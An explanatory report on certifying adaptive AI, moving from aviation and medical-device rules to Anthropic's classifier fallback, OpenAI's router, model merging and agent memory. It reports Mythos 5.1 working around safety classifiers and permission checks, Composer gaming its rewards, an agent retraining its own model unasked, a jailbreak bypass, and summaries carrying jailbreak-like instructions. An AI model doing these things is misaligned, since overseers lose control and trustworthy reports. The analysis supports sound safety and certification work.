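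"Impossible" is still too strong. Engineers might prove a low false alarm rate for some kinds of damage, such as an actuator that reports its own position and has visibly stopped. They could also lower $c$ by showing that the learning controller is safe on an intact aircraft, but then they would have to verify a learning controller, as Rushby also concludes. Rushby suggests splitting the proof into two parts. One would show that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable as long as the learned corrections are small, and the other that the corrections stay small as long as the conventional part works well.

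Wilkinson and colleagues' example controller has the same weakness, because a health-monitoring system may trigger the switch to learned parameters. They require that learning take control "only when appropriate" and propose ways to smooth the transition, but they do not explain how to certify the trigger. Stored modes for damage would need a similar detector, and its false alarms would be less dangerous only if those modes were also safe on an intact aircraft.

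Rushby sees a better use for learning in ordinary flight. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 gain schedules, and engineers have to certify each schedule and the blending between them. With a Simplex architecture, they could certify a smaller number of crude controllers that only have to be safe, and let a learning controller provide good performance within their limits.

### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

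Regulators now separate AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls these *learned AI* and *learning AI*. Developers train learned AI before deployment and keep it fixed in operation. They may train an improved version on data recorded in service, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it flies. A list of frozen models would count as learned AI under this definition if the selector is also fixed.

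The FAA says it is not possible to approve each version of a learning AI, so the safety case has to address the learning process itself. It treats these systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, such as continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification.

Freezing a model leaves some certification problems unsolved. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but not the software guidance that developers use to comply with them. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network because training produced them. Checking which statements the tests have run also reveals little, since one input can run almost all of a network's code. The FAA plans to gain experience with lower-risk functions first, using conditions tailored to each project.

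The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a firmer position. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. EASA expects developers to retrain a model offline, introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process, and monitor it in service for signs that its performance has changed. EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI that assists people or works with them, built by supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) or unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without such answers).

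In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its guidance, the Concept Paper on AI. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, and automation that runs without a person present (EASA, 2026). Including reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight, because developers can train such a system in a simulator and then freeze it. The announcement does not mention relaxing the restriction on learning in flight. In September 2026, an EASA paper for Asia-Pacific regulators still described both documents as proposals, so neither was yet binding (EASA, 2026).

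The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, describes the group's machine-learning framework as still under development. The planned first version of the standard covers only models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. That scope suits a frozen camera-based taxiing system, for example, but excludes a controller that keeps adjusting its weights in flight.

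### Approving changes before they happen

Outside aviation, some rules let a manufacturer get changes approved in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

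Article 43(4) applies this idea to systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore does not rule out learning in deployment, but the provider has to specify beforehand what the learning may change. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

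Article 43(4) does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that section. Article 43 is in a different section, so EASA can exclude learning in operation even though the Act allows for it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider carries out the assessment for many high-risk uses.

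Under a plan of this kind, the regulator approves an update procedure and in effect accepts any future $\theta$ that passes its test. Those settings may not exist yet, so their safety depends on how well the test detects a bad one. With a certified set of modes, engineers have already tested the settings $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$, and the regulator can examine the evidence before any of them runs.

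A plan has to limit the number of attempts as well as set a pass mark, because a model that falls short of the mark will sometimes pass by luck. Suppose an update to software that looks for strokes in brain scans must detect at least 92 percent of the strokes in a test set. If the test set contains 200 strokes, a model whose true detection rate is 90 percent passes about one time in five. If the developer tries ten such models, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent. With 1,000 strokes, each model's chance falls to about 2 percent, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes falls to about 16 percent.

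If a rule lets each version be one percentage point worse than the previous one, ten updates can lower performance by ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Setting a fixed minimum for every version prevents this. A lucky test result can also mislead a developer who chooses modes before certification, but the regulator can ask for more evidence about those exact modes before approving them.

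An update procedure can extend coverage to cases that a closed list of models might not handle. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, for example, the manufacturer can collect images and retrain the software. A manufacturer can also combine the two approaches by using the procedure to add tested modes to the list. The monitor and fallback in ASTM's F3269 are another way to allow updates.

An update procedure cannot help an aircraft that has just been damaged, because retraining and testing a new version takes far longer than the few seconds the pilot may have.

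## Switching and blending tested AI models

A language model produces text by passing its input through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called *weights*. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so such a model fits the FAA's definition of learned AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered several models inside one product, with software that decides which one answers. Both companies face the same four questions as the designers of a gain schedule, except that the conditions are the requests people type.

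### What could count as a mode

Four parts of a deployed language model could play the role of a mode:

| Possible mode | What it fixes | What may select it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | All the weights | A router, a safety classifier or the user |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights added to a shared model | The application, for each task or customer |
| Steering setting | A vector added to the model's internal signals, and its strength | The developer's software |
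| System prompt | Instructions that the model receives before the user's text | The application |

The companies use other terms for their products. Anthropic writes about configurations and fallbacks, and OpenAI writes about a unified system with a router. The models also aren't certified the way an aircraft controller is. The companies publish *system cards*, which report how a model behaved in tests, but those tests only sample the requests it may receive. Engineers can calculate how a controller will respond at speeds between two they have tested, but nobody can yet calculate how a model will respond to a request whose wording falls between two tested ones.

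Even a system prompt can change a test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models it released in June reports worse responses than before in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. A new system prompt on Anthropic's website largely fixed the problem. A developer who runs the same weights under another prompt may not get that improvement, so a mode includes both the model and its prompt.

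### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards but limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, because the model was unusually good at exploiting software vulnerabilities and might help someone develop biological weapons.

Those safeguards included *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities in order to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

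This resembles a Simplex architecture with Fable 5 as the advanced controller and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. However, a Simplex fallback takes over because engineers have proved that it can keep the plant safe, while Opus 4.8 does so because it can do less harm. Nobody has proved that its answers are harmless, and its own safeguards may block the request again.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. That figure is a trigger rate, not an error rate. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse and 5 percent of sessions trigger a classifier. Then at least 49 of every 50 triggered sessions are harmless, even if the classifiers catch every attempt. If they missed half the attempts, the trigger rate would barely change.

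The false alarms were partly deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. F3269's gap between the trigger threshold and the outer safety boundary involves the same tradeoff, but engineers can calculate that gap from speeds and delays, while Anthropic has to judge how suspicious a sentence looks.

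The fallback also costs performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88 percent for Mythos 5 and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9 percent of trials and scored 84.3 percent. If fallbacks struck tasks at random and the handover cost nothing, the expected score would be

$$0.791 \times 88 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

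Chance could explain much of the missing 2.6 points. Tasks that trigger the classifiers may also be harder than average, or Opus may do worse when it continues work that Fable began. The scores don't show which of these explanations apply.

### A selector that changed every few weeks

Anthropic revised the safeguards repeatedly in their first three months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
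|---|---|---|
| 11 June | A visible fallback replaces hidden limits on AI development work | Users can see every switch |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces a retrained cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases, but flags more harmless coding |
| August | Anthropic rewrites the biology classifier's rules and retrains it | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks |
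| 1 September | Fable 5.1 replaces the model and updates the safeguards | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch |

The June retraining followed a failure of the selector. Before launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal *jailbreak*, a technique that disables all of a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one of them. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of their report. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

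Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bypass therefore showed that the selector had failed, but not that the failure had released any ability unique to Fable 5. The 99 percent figure applies only to that bypass technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would catch a new one.

The August change, by contrast, loosened a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocking almost all biology queries at launch let the company release the model weeks or months earlier. The new classifier lets through more questions about symptoms and lab results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic reports checking that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate of missed requests to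 compare with the 85 percent.

Changing the selector changes the whole system even if every model stays the same, so each new selector invalidates some of the earlier evidence. In aviation terms, Anthropic retrains the selector offline and releases it in versions that a regulator could examine one at a time.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed different fallbacks for different topics. Biology and chemistry requests could go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. A narrow set of AI development tasks, such as designing specialized chips, could also trigger a switch. These switches most inconvenience people who work in these fields. Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology research and warned cybersecurity users to expect frequent fallbacks.

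### Hidden limits and unidentified modes

The limits that Anthropic withdrew on 11 June were safeguards against using Fable 5 to build competing models. They were designed to make the model less effective rather than switch to another one. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the original system card's description of the methods, which were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and did not intend to tell affected users.

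Fortune (2026) reports a major backlash from AI researchers and developers within hours of the release. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, calls the hidden limits a serious mistake and notes that Anthropic replaced them within 48 hours. Willison objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers.

Secrecy also makes the system harder to test. A user who gets a poor answer from a hidden mode may blame the question, the model or a random error. Visible switching does not fully solve this problem. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. Testers who average all the answers measure a mixture of models, and the mixture depends on how often their questions trigger the classifiers.

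### Testing the switch as well as the models

Most of Anthropic's safety evidence comes from testing each model separately. In its main audit for the June release, another AI model probed Mythos 5, without the fallback, in about 2,900 simulated investigations. A smaller audit of about 440 investigations tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on, using scenarios designed to elicit misuse. Anthropic reports that more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus, and that Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8.

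Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a similar test with about 720 investigations. This time, the fallback made behavior slightly worse on several measures. According to Anthropic, this is because a less aligned model, one more willing to act against its developer's intentions, sometimes takes over. That model can also give a malicious user less help, and at scores this low the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help.

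The cause was probably Opus 4.8 more than Opus 5, because Opus 5 had scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main audit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the handover, because Fable 5.1 with fallback and Mythos 5.1 without it differ in both the models and the classifiers. Testers could isolate it by giving the same final request to an Opus model that had handled the whole conversation and to one that had just taken over from Fable. A difference would be equivalent to the bump when one controller takes over another's memory.

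After a switch, Opus reruns the blocked request and handles the rest of the conversation until the user returns to Fable. This prevents rapid switching, as in the original Simplex designs. A user who switches back may trigger the fallback again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If a user turns automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Programs that use the model through Anthropic's developer interface have no fallback unless the developer sets one up. A safety test therefore has to specify the product and its settings as well as the model.

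The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and web search results, so Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a switch. A programmer might lose access to Fable because a downloaded file contains sample malicious code. The X-31's gain schedule similarly responded to false airspeed readings, although a false alarm from the classifiers usually only reduces performance.

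Fable 5.1 checks cybersecurity requests in two stages. A simple detector called a *probe* monitors the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate language model, which uses the probe's verdict to help decide whether to block it. These classifiers triggered consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 still blocked more harmless defensive coding than Opus 5 did.

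Sha's condition that the advanced component cannot interfere with the switch is also harder to guarantee with AI models. While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In these and a few related incidents, which made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task. An unverified flight controller might issue a bad command, but it would not normally work around its decision module.

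### OpenAI's router and what it learned

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this." Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models took over.

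Many users had expected a single model, and some blamed the router for answers that seemed worse than before. Fortune (2025) also reports that users were distressed to lose earlier models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. A selector that optimizes for correct answers could easily miss what those users valued. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, which limits what outsiders can check.

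The router kept learning in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes it as "continuously trained on real signals," including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. This could mean constant updates or frequent retraining in batches. Either way, the system combined selection with learning, because the router changed in response to deployment data even if the modes stayed fixed.

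A change in the router can alter the safety of the whole product without touching any model. Suppose that on some kind of sensitive request, the fast model gives a harmful answer 2 percent of the time and the reasoning model 0.5 percent. If the router sends 80 percent of these requests to the reasoning model, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.8\%$$

If users prefer faster answers and the router learns to send only 40 percent of the requests there, the rate rises to 1.4 percent. The signals OpenAI names might not reveal this, because a user may prefer a harmful answer.

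Designers can limit the damage by making every model safe enough for every request that might reach it. In this example, the overall rate cannot exceed 2 percent, whatever the router learns. A learning selector is therefore much less worrying if it only balances speed and quality when choosing among models that are all safe enough. This argument does not apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic did not consider the model safe for the public without its classifiers.

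In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its router would also begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. This gave the router a safety role. OpenAI's router switches to a model that reasons more because the user may need a better answer, while Anthropic's fallback for Fable switches to a less capable model because the user may be dangerous. OpenAI's router can err by leaving a vulnerable person with the less careful model or by overriding a user's choice when there was no need.

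The GPT-5 system card also stated a plan to merge the separate models into one. That would remove the router, but the single model could still decide internally how long to think, and testers could no longer examine that decision as a separate component.

### Why the average of two good models can fail

Developers can blend models instead of switching between them. One common method, *model merging*, averages the weights of two or more networks to produce a single network whose weights differ from those of each original. It became popular in 2023 and 2024 because it needs little or no further training.

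A network with one input and two weights shows why tests of the parents don't cover it. Let

$$y = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

The settings $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both compute $y = x$, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. Their average is $(0,0)$, which computes $y = 0$ for every input. With a share $\lambda$ of the second network, both weights equal $1-2\lambda$ and the output is

$$y = (1-2\lambda)^2\,x$$

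Suppose this tiny network decides whether to refuse a request, and it refuses when $y$ is above 0.5. A harmful request with $x = 1$ gives $y = 1$ in both parents, so both refuse. But a blend complies whenever the second network's share is between about 15 and 85 percent. Testing the parents and blends with shares of 5 and 10 percent would not reveal the problem.

Averaging outputs would not have this effect, since the average of $x$ and $x$ is $x$. But the developer would then have to run both networks. In a network with only one layer, averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same result. With two layers, the weights multiply each other, and the merged network's multiplier is

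$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1+b_2}{2} = \frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{2} - \frac{(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)}{4}$$

The last term is the error that averaging the weights introduces. It equals 1 for the two networks above, but only 0.0025 for networks with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1.1,1.1)$. Merging is therefore more likely to work when the parent models have similar weights, as when developers train both briefly from the same starting point. Similar weights don't prove that a merge is safe, though, because a language model has billions of weights in many layers, and a small change may make it comply with a request it had only just refused.

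Merging two tested networks raises a problem similar to that of the two matrices in the section on switching, which became unstable when mixed. Control engineers can sometimes find a common Lyapunov function, which proves that every blend is stable, but testing two networks separately provides no such guarantee for the merged network.

### Combining adapters and steering vectors

An adapter changes a model without replacing all its weights. The usual kind, a *low-rank adapter*, adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table $W$ in the model:

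$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 contains 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. A company can therefore keep one large model and many adapters, perhaps one for legal writing and another for customer service.

A developer can use two adapters together by adding both products to $W$, giving $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. Averaging the $A$ tables and the $B$ tables separately would bring back the problem of the two-weight network, because reversing every sign in both $A$ and $B$ leaves their product unchanged. Adding the products avoids that problem, but the adapters can still interfere with each other.

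Suppose the original model gives a harmful request a refusal score of 1 and refuses above 0.5. One adapter makes the model more agreeable, and another makes it follow instructions more literally. Each adapter alone lowers the score to 0.7 and passes a safety test. If their effects add, using both lowers the score to 0.4 and the model complies. Ten adapters have 45 possible pairs and 1,023 possible combinations, including each adapter alone, so testing only individual adapters leaves 1,013 combinations untested.

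*Steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations. Developers find a direction $v$ associated with some behavior, for example by comparing activations from cheerful and neutral text, and add it at one layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Limiting $\alpha$ bounds the change at that layer, much as limiting a controller's gain does, but it doesn't bound behavior as simply. Suppose the model refuses requests with a refusal score above 0.5, and each unit of strength lowers that score by 0.2. A request that starts at 1 reaches the threshold when $\alpha$ is 2.5, while one that starts at 0.6 reaches it when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The safe limit therefore depends on the harmful requests closest to the threshold, which testers may not have found.

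Testing zero and full strength is not enough either. Many networks contain units that output nothing until their input passes a threshold. Three of them can combine to give

$$f(\alpha) = \max(0,\alpha) - 2\max(0,\alpha-1) + \max(0,\alpha-2)$$

This is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$ but reaches 1 at $\alpha = 1$. If a high value of $f$ caused a harmful answer, a model could pass at both extremes and fail in between.

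Steering can also affect behavior that it does not target. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic steered the model away from its internal signs of awareness that a grader would score its work, and this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. That is not a safety failure, but it shows why testers have to check more than the behavior developers meant to change. The hidden limits of June 2026 could have raised the same problem, since Anthropic planned to use steering vectors and extra training on a model whose main tests ran without them.

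The small networks here show that a blend can lose a safe behavior that both parents have, but not how often this happens in large models. Developers have to measure that for each blend. A blend with fixed proportions is no harder to test than any other model, because the developer can merge the weights, freeze the result and run the full set of safety tests on it as a new mode.

A selector that adjusts the proportions during operation requires far more testing. Mixing five models in steps of 10 percent gives 1,001 possible blends, and testing all of them would still leave the proportions between the steps untested. Restricting the selector to a short list of tested blends gives up some flexibility, but every blend that runs has passed its own tests.

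## How AI agents adapt with frozen weights

A model that has passed its tests can still behave in untested ways, because its output depends on what it reads as well as on its weights. This matters most for *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, search the web or edit files. Before each step, the software assembles a *context*: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's behavior as a policy

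$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$$

which gives the probability of each possible output for weights $\theta$ and context $c$. Freezing $\theta$ fixes this function, but behavior still changes whenever $c$ does.

The number of possible contexts is enormous. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token context can take $50{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{94}$. Most are gibberish, but if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, about $10^{70}$ would remain. Agents often read many thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible contexts far larger.

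A simple controller shows how a fixed function can adapt. Suppose a program computes $u = c\,e$, where $e$ is the error and $c$ is a number it reads from memory. The program never changes, yet it can act as a controller with any gain. The MH-96's circuits didn't change in flight either; only its gain setting did. If an agent's software updates the context from earlier results, then

$$c_{n+1} = h(c_n, \text{data}_n)$$

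This is the first section's rule for learning in deployment, with the context in place of the parameters. Under the FAA's definitions, such an agent is learned AI because its weights are fixed, but it still adapts in operation.

### How earlier text changes later behavior

*In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples in the context. A fixed formula can do this. Given pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new $x$, let it predict

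$$y = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}\,x$$

Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a simple model with frozen weights predicts 6 for $x = 3$. Given (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same model predicts −3. Language models show this effect with text, through a far more complicated calculation. A language model that has read three dates in a company's house style will usually write the fourth in that style, and the effect ends when the examples leave the context.

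*Persistent memory* makes such effects last. The agent saves notes outside the model, and its software adds the relevant ones to later contexts, so a note about a customer's preferences can change a reply weeks later. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of production agents.

An agent can also save a *skill*, a written procedure that it follows again on similar tasks. If the procedure is bad, the agent repeats that too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple software call and keeps using it. A *self-written tool* is a program that the agent stores and runs later. It changes what the agent can do as well as what it reads, and the agent may run it without rereading the code.

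Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain from its context. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments, such as fixing bugs in one code repository. The agent attempted each new task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Without a record of earlier tasks, the agent succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Replaying earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4 percent with frozen weights, and also training the weights raised it only to 51.6 percent.

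About nine tenths of the total gain therefore came from context alone. The agent also needed fewer lookups, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its own work. Training the weights helped restore both steps.

### Agents that become less safe by improving themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses *misevolution* to mean changes an agent makes to itself that cause unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it found. In another, software searched for the arrangement of model calls, or *workflow*, that solved the most programming problems. The researchers then gave both systems harmful coding requests. They also tried adding a caution to the first agent's prompt, telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules.

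| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved strategies | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Saved strategies | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights stayed the same throughout. The improved workflow generated three answers and picked the best, which looked harmless. But the selection step favored detailed answers, so it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulated message.

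Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories of past actions and ratings for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models given these histories, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent only reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model acted unsafely in any case. The researchers designed the histories to mislead the models, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

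In a simulation of 100 customer service interactions, an agent's memory developed by itself. The agent behaved steadily at first, and the test at round 50 gave no warning, but its safety collapsed at round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The researchers checked only ten test requests every ten rounds, in one scenario, so they cannot say how common such collapses are.

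### Harmless notes that cause harm later

Memory can cause problems even without misleading ratings or an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that handled two emails about severance pay, one promising £15,000 and the other £25,000. It summarized them as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it answered £20,000. Both emails were accurate, but nobody had authorized the assistant's promise to the third employee.

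To measure such effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues had to separate them from changes in the incoming work. When they ran an agent on emails from the energy company Enron as it approached collapse, violations accumulated with or without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. They therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the tests alter it. They counted a violation only if the agent answered safely without memory, answered unsafely with it, and used unsafe content traceable to a stored item.

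In simulated medical and university offices, violation rates rose to between 30 and 50 percent for memory systems that searched broadly through old material. The rate stayed flat, often at 10 to 20 percent, for a system that kept only recent exchanges. The researchers had picked requests that were likely to cause violations, so ordinary rates would be lower, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

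They found a similar trend in agents that work directly on a developer's computer. Each agent had saved a workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords if it followed the note carelessly. Adding as many as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes made exposure more frequent in all seven combinations of model and software. With GPT-5.4, the final exposure rate was 10 percent on one platform and 30 percent on the other. The difference was only four requests out of 20, but the weights were identical, so testing the model on one platform doesn't establish how it behaves on another.

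An agent's behavior can also change during a long task, within a single session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember instructions in such runs helped.

### Updating weights after release

Changing the weights after release is much rarer than changing the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that freezing a frontier model's weights protects it, because if each user's feedback changed them, malicious users could teach the model racism and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

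Developers want models to learn in deployment because a frozen model doesn't know about software released after its training and may repeat a mistake that users have corrected many times. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticizes the current practice of discarding the experience models gather in use. Memory only partly substitutes for learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on sequences of tasks and finds that methods that revise the prompt adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on future tasks.

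The coding company Cursor already updates weights from customers' use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The current version of the Composer model serves users.
2. Software turns their reactions, such as keeping an edit or complaining, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

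In a comparison with real users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor used a similar method for Tab, its code-completion model, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Each Composer version is frozen while it serves users, so this is rapid retraining rather than continuous learning. But a release every five hours would produce more than 1,700 versions a year, too many for an outside regulator to examine each one. Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't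 write. Cursor caught that change by monitoring the model and corrected the reward.

Some research systems go further and change the weights themselves. *CLaaS* (2026) updates an agent's weights from its work in deployment while customers keep using the same chat interface. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such updates, because benchmark reports and safety reviews refer to one exact file. Its method leaves that file intact. A compressed model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each code stands for a small interval. If the stored value 0.50 covers the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, training may move the working weight to 0.53. Rounding it gives 0.50 again, so the operator can always recover the released model.

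With this method, models learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of new facts. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the old safety tests apply to the updated model, and one of their results shows that a model can fail even with every weight inside its interval. After a training run failed, they moved every weight back inside its interval, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for working models in the same study. The parameter limits in adaptive control were useful because engineers could prove that the controller was stable within them, but nobody has such a proof for these intervals.

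Weights stay frozen only if the agent cannot replace them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment from September 2026 in which one model powered both a coding agent and the application the agent maintained. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. It retrained the shared model and installed the new version, although nobody had mentioned training. They also showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal and make the model reproduce sensitive information. Agents were less likely to propose retraining when the application offered a clear fix. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on who approves the result.

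### Restricting what the agent can carry forward

Designers can bound this adaptation by limiting what enters the context. The strictest limit is a *session reset*, which erases everything after each task. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this lowers performance. The success rate was 28.8 percent instead of 49.4 percent, a loss of about two fifths of the successes. Their tasks shared an environment, so the loss would be smaller for unrelated tasks.

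A reset doesn't prevent drift during a long task, and it fails if anything that influences the agent's behavior survives it. Many agents summarize their progress when the context fills up, then continue from the summary. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* that OpenAI found 27 summaries with jailbreak-like instructions in one training run of an unreleased model, and that at least one changed later behavior. Files the agent leaves in its workspace can also change its later behavior.

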